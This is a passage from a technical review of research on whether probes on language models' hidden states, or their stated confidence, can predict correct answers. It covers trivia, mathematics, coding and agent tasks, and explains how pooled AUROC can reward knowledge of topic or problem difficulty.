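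Stated confidence was close to useless for several models. The large exception was Llama 3.3 70B, whose stated confidence reached 0.913 on arithmetic, compared with 0.835 for the probe. Part of that gap comes from the choice of layer. The researchers had chosen layer 76 using trivia. The same kind of probe at layer 32 reached 0.979 on arithmetic, but they could only identify that layer by using arithmetic questions with known grades.

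The cut-off learned from trivia also transferred badly to arithmetic. The trivia-trained probe for Llama 3.3 70B classified arithmetic questions with an accuracy of 0.520, compared with 0.943 for a probe whose direction and cut-off were both learned from arithmetic.

The evidence that scale helps is weaker here than in the Anthropic experiment. Cencerrado and colleagues found that directions from the 70-billion-parameter Llama transferred well between more pairs of datasets than those of the smaller models. But among directions trained on trivia, the larger Llama's did better than the smaller one's on towns and medals and slightly worse on birth years, arithmetic and GSM8K. The larger model had also been trained to follow instructions and the smaller had not, so size is not the only difference between them.

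### What the directions have in common

Trivia was also the best single source of training data. A direction learned from one of the narrower sets usually predicted success on that set but only sometimes transferred to others. The researchers suggest that a probe trained on a narrow set learns cues specific to one kind of question, and that TriviaQA's variety makes this less likely.

They also compared the directions using cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. Most of the directions from the narrow sets were nearly at right angles to each other. The main exceptions were the directions learned from towns and birth years, which were more similar to each other and to the trivia direction.

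Two kinds of success can share a signal even when their directions are nearly at right angles. The trivia direction ranked arithmetic questions at 0.78 to 0.86, even though the arithmetic direction was not among those most aligned with it. This is unsurprising in a space of thousands of dimensions. If correct and incorrect answers to arithmetic questions differed by the same amount along 100 separate axes, the difference-of-means direction would have a cosine similarity of only 0.1 with any one of them. A probe along that one axis could still rank the questions well if other variation along it were small. Test performance is therefore better evidence of a shared signal than the angle between two directions.

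Some models occasionally replied "I don't know", although the prompt required an answer in a fixed format. Questions that got this reply tended to have lower probe scores than questions that the models attempted and got wrong. Cencerrado and colleagues conclude that the trivia direction also captures confidence, and that a model gives this reply only when its confidence is very low.

That reading is plausible, but the labels may have contributed to the pattern. The researchers counted refusals as wrong answers in the training data, so a direction that separated refusals from everything else would have predicted some of the answers labelled wrong. Refusals may also be easier to predict than ordinary mistakes. If so, a probe would get a higher AUROC on a model that often refuses than on one that always guesses.

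### Is success at mathematics a separate signal?

Cencerrado and colleagues conclude from the poor results on GSM8K that recalling facts and reasoning about numbers may rely on different internal mechanisms for checking competence. The AUROC on GSM8K stayed near chance however many trivia questions they used for training. But their arithmetic results count against a simple division between facts and mathematics. A direction learned from trivia ranked one-step calculations about as well as it ranked trivia, and better in five of the six models, so the presence of numbers does not explain the poor results on GSM8K.

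The way the researchers asked the GSM8K questions also matters. Their prompt, reproduced in the paper's appendix, asks for a boxed integer and includes three examples whose answers give only the final number. In one, a gardener has ten yellow flowers, 80% more purple ones, and a quarter as many green ones as yellow and purple together, and the answer is given as 35. A model that follows this format has to carry out several steps without writing any of them down. The six models solved between 10.7% and 44.3% of the problems, with Llama 3.3 70B solving only about 36%. The DeepSeek model had been trained to reason at length before answering, but the researchers gave it the same kind of prompt as the others.

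The probe was therefore predicting whether a model could solve a word problem without writing out any steps, whereas people normally let these models work through mathematics step by step. The unusual prompt cannot be the whole explanation, because trivia-trained P(IK) still reached only 0.624 on GSM8K when Kadavath and colleagues let their model write out its reasoning.

When Cencerrado and colleagues trained new probes on GSM8K, the probes classified problems with an accuracy of 0.65 to 0.67, compared with 0.50 for the trivia-trained ones. These figures seem to give equal weight to right and wrong answers, because always predicting failure would otherwise score 0.89 for Mistral 7B. So the hidden states held some information about success that the trivia direction missed, but not much. Lugoloobi and colleagues trained probes on GSM8K for two Qwen models built for mathematics and got AUROCs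 of 0.72 to 0.78.

The choice of layer accounts for part of the shortfall. When the researchers picked the best layer for GSM8K in each model, the trivia direction reached 0.55 to 0.68. These figures are optimistic because the researchers used the GSM8K grades to pick the layer. For Ministral 8B, the best layer was the third of 36. The model has done little processing by that point, so a probe there is more likely to pick up features of the wording than an estimate of whether the model can solve the problem.

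Ashuach and colleagues found that on factual questions, probes on a model's own hidden states outperformed probes on another model's. On mathematics, they found no consistent advantage for a model's own hidden states at any depth, and on GSM1K, a set of word problems similar to GSM8K, probes on the other model's usually did better. They infer that a problem's structure determines its difficulty and that any capable model can extract that structure. When they reduced questions to their names and nouns, much of the predictive power remained on factual questions, but it disappeared on GSM1K.

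This would explain the pattern of transfer well. A probe trained on trivia can do well by responding to how familiar the people and places in a question are. In a word problem about flowers or hair clips, everything is familiar, and the difficulty lies in how the quantities relate. Simple arithmetic would resemble trivia in this respect, since small numbers are more familiar than large ones. If so, explaining the GSM8K failure does not require two separate mechanisms for checking competence. The trivia probe may just be measuring familiarity, which hardly varies between word problems.

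### Trivia-trained probes on newer models

*On Calibration of Large Language Models* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to a replication on recent models. They sampled 100 answers to each question and trained linear probes on the hidden state at the question's last token, averaged over all layers, which avoids choosing one. Their Brier score compares each prediction with the model's success rate on the question instead of with a single right or wrong answer. A perfect predictor would therefore score 0 even on questions that the model gets right half the time.

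All three models now get more than 93% of GSM8K right, so even a constant prediction can have a low Brier score. Predicting a model's average accuracy, *a*, for every question gives a Brier score of at most *a*(1 − *a*), the limit shown in the last column of the table.

| Model | GSM8K accuracy | Probe trained on trivia | Probe trained on GSM8K | Limit for a constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 93.3% | 0.138 | 0.036 | 0.062 |
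| Qwen3 8B | 93.6% | 0.241 | 0.038 | 0.060 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 95.8% | 0.027 | 0.029 | 0.041 |

For Olmo and Qwen, the trivia-trained probes did much worse than a constant prediction would have. For GPT-OSS-20B, the trivia-trained probe did slightly better than the one trained on GSM8K itself, but this may not show transfer. A constant prediction would probably score about 0.03 on that model, judging from the paper's random baseline, so the probe may have done little more than give high scores to nearly everything.

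Some of the decline probably comes from the change in base rate. Olmo gets 49% of the trivia questions right and 93% of GSM8K, so a probe that learned typical success rates from trivia would greatly underestimate its success on GSM8K. On AIME, a competition mathematics set, Olmo gets 47% right, and the trivia-trained probe scored 0.132, not much worse than the 0.109 of a probe trained on earlier AIME problems. But the base rate does not explain all of the decline. GPT-OSS-20B also has similar accuracies on trivia (65%) and AIME (69%), yet its trivia-trained probe scored 0.151, compared with 0.097 for its AIME-trained probe. The test included only 90 AIME problems, so neither comparison is precise.

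Transfer in the opposite direction could be very poor. Probes trained on GSM8K scored between 0.52 and 0.86 on SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions of which the three models answer only 2% to 4% correctly. The models almost always succeed on GSM8K, so the probes learned to predict success and kept doing so on SimpleQA.

Yang and colleagues conclude that probes do not transfer consistently between domains. But they report only Brier scores for transfer, which cannot show whether a trivia-trained probe ranked the mathematics problems well and only gave probabilities on the wrong scale.

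In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a linear probe on TriviaQA answers from Qwen3 14B and applied it unchanged to MATH-500, a set of 500 problems from MATH. The probe still separated correct from incorrect answers well, with an AUROC of 0.864, but its scores were poorly calibrated. The expected calibration error was 0.398, and the model got 94% of the answers right, so if the scores were consistently too low, they averaged about 0.55. The researchers attribute the miscalibration to the difference in accuracy between the two tasks, since the model had got 73% of the trivia questions right.

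An AUROC that high is hard to reconcile with completely separate signals for facts and mathematics. But Xi and colleagues read the hidden state after the model had written out its reasoning, just before it gave its answer. By then the text may contain false starts, corrections or a confident derivation, whereas a correctness predictor makes its estimate before any of this is written. The probe was also poor at telling right from wrong attempts at the same factual question, with an AUROC of about 0.65, so on facts it mostly measured which questions the model could answer. If the same is true on MATH-500, some of its ranking might be available before the reasoning starts. Their test does not show how much of the signal was already present at the end of the question and how much the written reasoning added.

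## Predicting success on mathematics and coding problems

A trivia question mostly tests whether a model can recall one fact, but solving a competition problem or writing a program takes many steps, and the model has not started them when the question ends. *Knowing When to Quit* (Davidov, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) points out that the prompt often reveals little about which line of reasoning a model will follow or where that reasoning will go wrong, even if the model always picks its most probable token.

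Success also depends on how much the model writes. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B has three settings for reasoning effort. When Lugoloobi and colleagues gave it the 30 problems of the 2025 AIME competition, it solved 12 at the low setting, 25 at medium and 28 at high. The model's weights were the same each time, so whether it can solve a given problem may depend on the setting. The researchers trained a separate probe for each setting.

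They also had to choose what counts as solving a problem:

- **Greedy success** means that the model's greedy answer is right.
- **Majority-vote success**, or maj@K, means that the most common answer among K samples is right.
- **Pass@K** means that at least one of K samples is right. If each sample succeeds with probability s, independently of the others, the chance of this is 1 − (1 − s)^K.

A model that is right on 20% of attempts will succeed at pass@5 about 67% of the time, but its majority-vote answer can still be wrong on most problems. Pass@K suits code because unit tests can identify a working program, whereas majority voting is hard to apply because two correct programs rarely match closely enough to count as the same answer.

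Lugoloobi and colleagues suggest that greedy success is easier to predict because greedy decoding involves no random sampling. For a Qwen mathematics model with 1.5 billion parameters, their probe had an average AUROC of 0.84 for greedy success and 0.76 for majority-vote success. But the averages cover three datasets, and on MATH, by far the largest, both figures were 0.84. Most of the gap came from AIME, where the model's greedy answers were correct on two of 30 problems. For the seven-billion-parameter version, the averages were 0.79 for greedy success and 0.80 for majority-vote success.

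### Difficulty for people and difficulty for the model

A probe could predict failure by recognising problems that people find hard. To test this, Lugoloobi and colleagues used about 4,000 problems from the AMC, an American school mathematics competition. Each problem has a difficulty score calculated from students' results using item response theory, which estimates the difficulty of questions and the ability of students together. The researchers trained one set of probes to predict this score and another to predict the model's own success rate on the same problems. They compared each set's predictions with the actual values using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated.

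The probes for human difficulty reached correlations of 0.83 to 0.87 across two Qwen mathematics models and the three settings of GPT-OSS-20B, while the probes for the model's own success reached only 0.40 to 0.64. So the probes on hidden states ranked problems more accurately by how hard students find them than by how likely the model was to get them wrong.

Some of this gap comes from the targets. Results from many students give a fairly smooth difficulty score, whereas five samples per problem from GPT-OSS-20B allow only six different success rates, and at high effort many problems share the highest rate. But noisy targets are unlikely to explain the whole gap, because the researchers took 50 samples per problem from the Qwen models and the correlation was still only 0.64.

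The question's wording also predicted human difficulty better than it predicted the model's success, the outcome the researchers cared about. Their word-count classifier (TF-IDF) scored 0.72 to 0.74 on human difficulty and 0.25 to 0.47 on the model's success. The probe, which uses the model's hidden states, outscored this classifier by 0.09 to 0.15 on human difficulty and by slightly more, 0.15 to 0.19, on the model's success.

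An earlier study, *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are* (Lugoloobi and Russell, 2025), reached a similar conclusion from weaker evidence. Lugoloobi and Russell probed 60 models and found best correlations of 0.88 for human difficulty on AMC problems and 0.81 on Codeforces programming problems. The best correlation was 0.58 on GSM8K, where the difficulty scores came from the results of other language models. The source of the scores may not explain this gap, because the problems were also different and those in GSM8K may vary less in difficulty. They also followed one small Qwen model through reinforcement learning on mathematics. As its accuracy improved, probes for human difficulty got better and probes for the model-derived scores got worse.

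At every effort setting, the probes trained on GPT-OSS-20B's own results predicted its failures on the AMC problems better than the human scores did. The probes therefore were not relying on human difficulty alone, but they could still have been relying on other features of the question.

### Does more reasoning make success harder to predict?

Lugoloobi and colleagues report that the probe's AUROC for GPT-OSS-20B fell from 0.78 at low reasoning effort to 0.64 at high, while accuracy rose from 86.6% to 92.0%. They conclude that extended reasoning makes the signal of success harder for a linear probe to detect. But the AUROC figures are averages over MATH, GSM8K and AIME, while the accuracy figures are for MATH alone, where the AUROC did not fall. The table separates the datasets and adds AMC, which is not in the average. All results are for majority votes of five.

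| Test set | Problems | Accuracy, low to high | Probe, low | Probe, medium | Probe, high | Word counts, low to high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 5,000 | 86.6% to 92.0% | 0.848 | 0.842 | 0.855 | 0.771 to 0.783 |
| AMC | 2,975 | 60.3% to 83.7% | 0.793 | 0.735 | 0.691 | 0.692 to 0.625 |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 90.0% to 94.4% | 0.767 | 0.660 | 0.680 | 0.670 to 0.627 |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 40.0% to 93.3% | 0.731 | 0.600 | 0.375 | 0.602 to 0.339 |

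AIME accounts for about four-fifths of the fall in the average, and its high-effort score depends on the only two problems that the model failed. (The paper gives this score as 0.375 in one place and 0.286 in another.)

The same two problems explain why performance appeared to recover when a small neural network replaced the linear probe. The high-effort average rose from 0.64 to 0.76, which the researchers take as a sign that the information was still there in a more complicated form. The network scored 0.858 on AIME but did worse than the linear probe on MATH and GSM8K and no better on AMC.

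AMC provides much better evidence of a decline, because the model still failed almost 500 test problems at high effort. A higher success rate does not by itself lower the expected AUROC, so something else must explain the fall from 0.793 to 0.691.

The probe may have had too few failures to learn from. The AMC training set has only 640 problems. If accuracy there was similar to accuracy on the test set, it included about 250 failures at low effort and about 100 at high effort. The MATH training set, with 6,000 problems, would still have included nearly 500 failures at high effort, and the AUROC there did not drop much.

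The remaining failures may also differ in kind. At low effort, a model fails many problems because they need more reasoning than it does, and such problems are often recognisable. More reasoning solves many of them, so careless slips, ambiguous questions and wrong reference answers make up a larger share of the remaining failures. The word-count classifier's results support this explanation, or the shortage of training failures, over a change in the hidden states. The classifier does not use the hidden states, yet its AUROC also fell on AMC, GSM8K and AIME and held steady on MATH.

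Still, the probe's performance fell more than the word-count classifier's on AMC, so the researchers may also be partly right that more reasoning puts more unwritten steps between the prediction and the answer. Retraining the low-effort probe with only 100 failures would help show how much of the decline remains unexplained.

### How much of a coding score is difficulty?

On LiveCodeBench, Lugoloobi and colleagues predicted whether any of five programs would pass the tests. Their highest AUROC, 0.91, was for a three-billion-parameter Qwen coding model, but the word-count classifier reached 0.86 for the same model.

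| Model | Tasks solved | Probe | Word counts | Prompt length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 3B | 14% | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.64 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 15% | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.61 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill 7B | 30% | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.59 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, low effort | 77% | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.64 |

Scores are highest for the weakest models. LiveCodeBench mixes easy, medium and hard tasks, and a weak model will solve mostly easy ones. Suppose the three tiers are equally common and a model solves 36% of the easy tasks, 6% of the medium ones and none of the hard ones, or 14% overall. A predictor that used only the tier would get an AUROC of 0.83. The probe's lead over word counts, about 0.05 for three of the four models, is therefore more informative than its AUROC of 0.91. The probe did not beat word counts for the DeepSeek model.

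In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, Carlo Di Cicco tested whether prompt length could explain a probe's success. He used 444 LiveCodeBench tasks and a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, which passed the tests on its first attempt 40.1% of the time. The probe had an AUROC of 0.881. Prompt length alone gave 0.657, and more flexible classifiers using prompt length did not improve on that.

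Di Cicco then removed the linear effect of prompt length from the hidden states. He fitted a straight line to predict each number in the hidden state from the number of tokens in the prompt, and kept only the difference between the actual and predicted values. A probe trained on these differences reached 0.842, so most of the signal does not come from a linear relation with length.

But length is a weak baseline, as the table above shows. Di Cicco did not control for difficulty tier or problem type, and did not train a classifier on the task's wording. Predictors based on word counts scored 0.83 to 0.86 for three of the models that Lugoloobi and colleagues tested on the same benchmark, so Di Cicco's score of 0.842 could largely reflect information in the question. The comparison is loose because the models, tasks and definitions of success differ.

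The experiment also limited each program to 1,024 tokens, so a task that needed a longer program would fail whether or not the model could solve it. A probe could learn to recognise such tasks. Di Cicco showed the model its error messages and let it try up to four more times, but it repaired only 20 of the 266 programs that had failed. Failures are easier to predict when most of them come from tasks that the model can't solve, or can't solve within the token limit, than when they are occasional slips.

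### Transfer between mathematics datasets

Probes trained on trivia questions did little better than chance on GSM8K. Probes trained on other mathematics problems did better, although the comparison involves different models and prompts. Lugoloobi and colleagues trained probes on MATH and on GSM8K and tested each probe on both datasets.

| Model | MATH, trained on MATH | MATH, trained on GSM8K | GSM8K, trained on GSM8K | GSM8K, trained on MATH |
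|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.844 | 0.796 | 0.762 | 0.727 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B | 0.841 | 0.760 | 0.758 | 0.730 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 0.846 | 0.794 | 0.767 | 0.720 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill 7B | 0.739 | 0.589 | 0.640 | 0.515 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, low | 0.845 | 0.662 | 0.761 | 0.710 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, medium | 0.850 | 0.540 | 0.629 | 0.725 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, high | 0.860 | 0.656 | 0.686 | 0.692 |

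For the three Qwen models, probes lost at most 0.08 when transferred between MATH and GSM8K in either direction. For GPT-OSS-20B, probes trained on MATH did about as well on GSM8K as probes trained on GSM8K, and better at medium effort, but probes trained on GSM8K lost 0.18 to 0.31 on MATH. GSM8K may be a poor source of training data for this model because the model fails so few of its problems, and some of those failures may reflect bad reference answers or answer formats. MATH has more failures and a wider range of problems.

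Lugoloobi and colleagues also tested transfer to AIME 2025, where scores ranged from 0.214 to 1.000. The perfect score was for the smallest Qwen model, which solved only one AIME problem, so the probe only had to rank that problem above the others.

Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring the Internal Monologue*, found the opposite asymmetry with a method that also uses the model's reasoning. They trained a probe on a separate set of worked solutions, applied it at every token, and trained a second classifier on how its score rose and fell. Training this classifier on MATH instead of GSM8K lowered its AUROC on GSM8K by 18.7 points (out of 100), while training it on GSM8K instead of MATH lowered its AUROC on MATH by only 3.3 points. Some of the GSM8K failures were correct answers in the wrong format, which may have made that dataset unusual. The two methods gave opposite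 results, so there is no good basis for saying that either dataset is generally better to train on.

Transfer across subjects within MATH looks easier. Chrabąszcz and colleagues held out each of the dataset's seven categories in turn and trained the second classifier on the other six. It beat the plain probe in 38 of 49 combinations of model and category, by 6.3 points on average. Patterns in how the score moves therefore carry over to new kinds of mathematics, but this comparison doesn't measure how much accuracy a predictor loses on a category it has never seen.

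Probes may transfer less well to arithmetic than between other kinds of reasoning. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes on the written reasoning from one task and tested them on the reasoning from others. Almost all transferred better than chance. For Llama 3.1 8B, the average AUROC was 0.62 to 0.75 for transfer between logical, temporal, spatial, causal and linguistic tasks, but only 0.55 to 0.63 for transfer from these tasks to arithmetic.

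### From mathematics to code

Lugoloobi and colleagues did not test transfer between mathematics and code, but Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues tested it with a different kind of predictor in *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026). They used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3 models to decide, before answering, whether to solve a problem or pass it to a stronger model. The reward was +1 if the decision matched the model's earlier results on that problem and −1 otherwise. A mathematics problem counted as solvable if at least one of five attempts was right.

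They then applied the trained models to 722 Python problems without further training and scored the decisions with macro-F1. Macro-F1 is the average of two F1 scores, one for decisions to solve a problem and one for decisions to pass it on. The F1 score for solving combines the share of "solve" decisions that were right with the share of solvable problems that the model chose to solve. Training on mathematics raised the macro-F1 of the 1.7-billion-parameter model from 0.36 to 0.64, and training on science questions raised that of the 4-billion-parameter model from 0.41 to 0.63.

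The starting scores are low because the untrained models attempted every problem. A fairer baseline for the smaller model is attempting a random 83% of problems, the same share it attempted after training. That would score about 0.46, so the trained model's 0.64 is still a clear improvement.

The decisions may partly reflect how difficult the problems are in general. On Omni-MATH, a new set of olympiad problems, the four-billion-parameter model chose to attempt 90.7% of the easiest problems and 5.8% of the hardest. Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues tested this explanation on the Python problems by comparing the decisions with the results of OLMoE, an unrelated model. With OLMoE's success rate held constant, the decisions still correlated with the model's own success rate at 0.22 to 0.32. With the model's own success rate held constant, they correlated with OLMoE's at only 0.04 to 0.09. So the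 decisions reflected more than how difficult the problems were for OLMoE, though one other model's results are an imperfect measure of general difficulty.

This is the best evidence of transfer from mathematics to code, but it does not show that a fixed probe would transfer. The training changed the model's weights, and the model could have started working on the problem in the roughly 150 tokens it wrote to explain and give its decision. A version that gave its decision first did about as well in three settings, which suggests that writing the explanation first was not essential.

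### What the first steps of reasoning add

A system can also predict the outcome after the model has started working. Chrabąszcz and colleagues found that their predictions of mathematical errors were nearly at their best after about the first 5% of the reasoning. Davidov and colleagues trained a probe to estimate the chance of success at every token, and stopped the model when the estimate fell too low. On olympiad problems, Microsoft's Phi-3 was right 16% of the time. When the system abandoned 90% of its attempts, the remaining answers were right 64% of the time, compared with 34% for the alternatives they tested.

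These gains could come from the reasoning or from information already in the question. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, Kirin (2026) tried to separate the two on synthetic logic puzzles, using a model with 2.6 billion parameters that runs its layers four times for each token. A probe that read the first 48 tokens of reasoning, before the model had stated any answer, had an AUROC of 0.758, compared with only 0.515 for the model's confidence in those tokens.

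On a second set of puzzles, Kirin added simple features of the question, such as the number of rules and the length of the proof, to the baseline. The hidden states of the early tokens then improved the AUROC by only about 0.05, which could be due to chance. When the baseline also included the hidden state from the end of the prompt, the gain was similar, from 0.709 to 0.758, but its interval excluded zero. The early tokens still helped to distinguish right from wrong attempts at the same puzzle, which a prediction from the question alone cannot do. On GSM8K, both kinds of gain could be due to chance.

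### Coding agents

Coding agents edit files in a repository and run tests, sometimes for many minutes. Outsiders cannot read the hidden states of the leading commercial models, so researchers have mostly prompted these models to state their confidence.

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested three leading models of the time on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, where the average solution changes 107 lines in four files. Before any attempt, each model could read the repository but not run or change anything.

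| Model | Success rate | AUROC before starting | AUROC after seeing the solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 0.64 | 0.55 |

With only 100 tasks, the uncertainty is large. The 95% interval for Claude's early score is 0.49 to 0.78, and none of the differences between the two columns is statistically significant. The evidence of overconfidence is much clearer. Gemini's early estimates averaged 99%, which leaves almost no room to rank one task above another.

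Other tests of stated confidence also found overconfidence. In *Blind Spots* (2026), models estimated their chances of success on command-line tasks from the description alone. GLM-5.2 overestimated its chances by 13 to 15 percentage points and Qwen3.5-9B by 38 to 41. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) found that overconfidence on shorter coding tasks fell with each successive Claude model it tested, but reasoning models were no better than others at predicting their success.

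Probes may do better when researchers can access an agent's hidden states. *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents* (2026) found that linear probes could predict the outcome of an edit up to 25 steps before the agent made it. This is narrower than predicting whether the agent will complete the whole task.

Much of the variation in success on these tasks reflects differences that exist before the agent starts. *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (Shi and Assunção, 2026) studied seven models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues, and scored each issue by how many of 16 other models had failed it. This score, which uses nothing about the run, predicted failure with an AUROC of 0.92. Classifiers that read the agent's first 20 steps, but not the issue, reached only about 0.62. A new issue has no such record, so a practical predictor would have to estimate its difficulty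 from the description and the code.

Even a perfect estimate made before a run cannot capture differences between runs of the same model on the same issue. Shi and Assunção also analysed repeated runs by two older Llama models on 522 issues. Differences between such runs accounted for 42% of the variation in outcomes, and the difficulty of the issue accounted for 53%.

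## How pooled scores reward knowing the topic

Researchers usually pool all their test questions and compute one AUROC. Many of the question pairs it compares span two topics, and a predictor can rank those pairs well based only on which topics the model is good at, even if it can't distinguish between questions on the same topic.

### Splitting AUROC into two parts

Suppose the test questions fall into groups, such as topics. Of all the pairs of one right and one wrong answer, let λ be the share in which both questions come from the same group. Then

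pooled AUROC = λ × within-group AUROC + (1 − λ) × between-group AUROC

A group with r right answers and w wrong ones contributes r × w same-group pairs. λ is the sum of these products over all groups, divided by the product of the total number of right answers and the total number of wrong ones. Bulut (2026) applies this formula to language models in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*. *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (2022) gives a version for clinical risk scores and cites Kallus and Zhou (2019) for the between-group part.

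Suppose a model gets 80% of 1,000 geography questions right and 20% of 1,000 questions about regional sport. One predictor uses only the topic, giving every geography question a score of 0.8 and every sport question 0.2. Another ranks the questions within each topic perfectly but scores every geography question below every sport question.

| Right answer from | Wrong answer from | Pairs | Topic-only predictor | Predictor with low geography scores |
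|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geography | Geography | 160,000 | tie | correct order |
| Sport | Sport | 160,000 | tie | correct order |
| Geography | Sport | 640,000 | correct order | wrong order |
| Sport | Geography | 40,000 | wrong order | correct order |
| **Pooled AUROC** | | | 0.80 | 0.36 |

In 320,000 of the million pairs, both questions come from the same topic, so λ is 0.32. The topic-only predictor gives both questions in each of these pairs the same score, so its within-topic AUROC is 0.5. It ranks 640,000 of the other 680,000 pairs correctly, so its between-topic AUROC is 0.941. The pooled AUROC is therefore 0.32 × 0.5 + 0.68 × 0.941 = 0.80, although the predictor cannot distinguish between questions on the same topic.

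The other predictor has a within-topic AUROC of 1 but a between-topic AUROC of only 0.059. Its pooled AUROC is 0.36, which is worse than guessing. Adding a suitable constant to the geography scores could fix this without reordering the geography questions.

With more topics, pooling can hide good ranking almost completely. *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?* (Movahhedrad, Hasani Balyani and Mousavi Davoudi, 2026) describes a predictor that ranks perfectly within every group but whose scores for different groups barely overlap. With K groups of equal size, if the model answers half the questions in each correctly, the pooled AUROC is 1/2 + 1/(2K), or 0.55 for ten groups.

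Milder versions occur in real data. *Adversarial Concept Search* (2026) used the geometry of a model's features to predict which topics the model would do badly on in a given language. The predictions often had a moderate or strong correlation with accuracy within a language, but a weak one when all the languages were pooled, because some languages are harder for the model than others.

Pooling can also change which of two methods looks better. Movahhedrad and colleagues compared 35 methods of scoring uncertainty in one language model's answers on four datasets, including TriviaQA and GSM8K. On one half of the data, they found 239 pairs of methods in which one method beat the other on every dataset. In 66 of those pairs, the losing method did better when the four datasets were pooled in some proportion. But many such reversals depended on how the researchers graded the answers. Of 62 reversals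 found in the other half of the data, only 13 held up in the first half under all three definitions of a correct answer.

### Topics and problems are different groups

The groups in the formula can also be individual problems, each with many attempts by the same model. A correctness predictor gives every attempt at a problem the same score, so even a perfect predictor has a within-problem AUROC of exactly 0.5. For example, if a model correctly gives the author of *Middlemarch* on 95% of attempts and a minor politician's birth year on 5%, a predictor that detects this difference still gets 0.5 on each question. A within-topic AUROC of 0.5, by contrast, would mean that the predictor cannot tell which questions on a topic the model will get right.

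Within-problem scores matter for probes meant to detect how an attempt is going. In *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models*, David (2025) trained linear probes on hidden states from the first few tokens of a model's written reasoning about MATH problems. After four tokens, the probes predicted whether the final answer would be right with an average AUROC of 0.84. David concluded that a reasoning model's internal assessment of its success tends to emerge after only a few tokens.

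Half of the 1,500 problems were easy and half were hard. Qwen3 8B solved 85.1% of the easy ones and 32.1% of the hard ones, so a predictor that reported only whether a problem was easy or hard would get an AUROC of 0.77. David also scored the two halves separately and got AUROCs of 0.77 on the easy problems and 0.72 on the hard ones, so the probe detected more than which half a problem came from. But the model attempted each problem only once, so the remaining signal could come from differences in difficulty within each half rather than from how an attempt started.

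To separate these explanations, Bulut used a public dataset in which a seven-billion-parameter DeepSeek R1 Distill model attempted each of 128 MATH problems 256 times. A probe that closely followed David's method had a pooled AUROC of 0.849 after four tokens, almost the same as the original result. Within problems, its AUROC was 0.496 (95% interval 0.466 to 0.527). The within-problem figure comes from the 22 problems with enough right and wrong attempts to compare, which account for 94% of the failures.

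The within-problem score stayed near chance at all ten points tested, up to 512 tokens. The pooled score fell to 0.586 after 16 tokens. Bulut suggests that the earliest hidden states still carry information about the prompt, and that this information fades as the model writes. If so, the early-token probe, which read the hidden state four tokens into the response, was in effect predicting correctness from information about the prompt.

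A probe trained on pooled data might miss a signal that exists only within problems. Bulut therefore subtracted each problem's average hidden state and trained a new probe, but its within-problem AUROC was only 0.490 after four tokens and never rose above 0.556. Separate probes for each problem found a strong early signal in only three of the 22, with AUROCs of 0.78 to 0.92. In two of these, the failed attempts were four to six times shorter than the successful ones, apparently because the model had answered without reasoning first.

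Bulut also measured how well a predictor can do with no information about the attempt being scored. The data were 192,315 answers by DeepSeek-R1 to mathematics problems. Each answer's score was the share of the model's other attempts at the same problem that were right, and 92% of the problems had only one other attempt. This difficulty proxy had an AUROC of 0.873, within the range of 0.79 to 0.95 that papers on probes of reasoning report.

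The proxy uses the model's own record on that exact problem, which may reflect what this particular model knows, so it is not the same as knowing the topic. The 0.873 shows that differences between problems can produce a high pooled AUROC, but not that anyone could have predicted those differences from the wording of the problems.

### Stated confidence in six subject areas

*The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (Cacioli, 2026) computed AUROC separately by subject area for 33 models. The models answered up to 1,500 multiple-choice exam questions from MMLU, which covers many subjects, and stated their confidence from 0 to 100 with each answer. Pooling affects this stated confidence in the same way as it affects the scores of trained predictors, which are computed before the model answers.

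Averaged across models, AUROC was highest for applied professional subjects such as law and medicine (0.750) and lowest for natural science (0.662) and formal reasoning (0.655). The differences between subjects can be much larger for a single model, and its overall AUROC doesn't show them. Gemini 2.5 Pro had an overall AUROC of 0.712, but 0.889 on applied subjects and 0.485 on natural science.

For GPT-5.4, the overall AUROC was 0.649, while the average AUROC across its six areas was 0.695. Confidence that is too low in some areas relative to others would produce this gap. Weighting may also explain some of the gap, because areas with more errors contribute more of the pairs used to calculate the overall figure.

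Knowing the subject area would not have helped much on this test, because average accuracy ranged only from 83% on applied subjects to 92% on the humanities. If the test had contained only those two areas, with the same number of questions from each, a predictor that reported only the area would have had an AUROC of about 0.61.

The results for individual models are much less reliable than the averages. Cacioli randomly split the questions into halves and compared each model's pattern across the six areas in one half with its pattern in the other. The median correlation was 0.16, whereas the models' overall AUROCs correlated at 0.87 between halves. Most models made few mistakes, so half of the 198 combinations of model and area had 20 errors or fewer, and a typical 95% interval was 0.20 wide.

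The difference between Gemini 2.5 Pro's two scores is too large for sampling noise alone to explain. But it is the largest such difference among 33 models, so chance has probably exaggerated it, and the model's run covered only 981 questions. The areas are also loose groupings, since across models, AUROCs for two subjects in the same area were no more closely related than those for subjects in different areas.

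### Ways to separate topic from question

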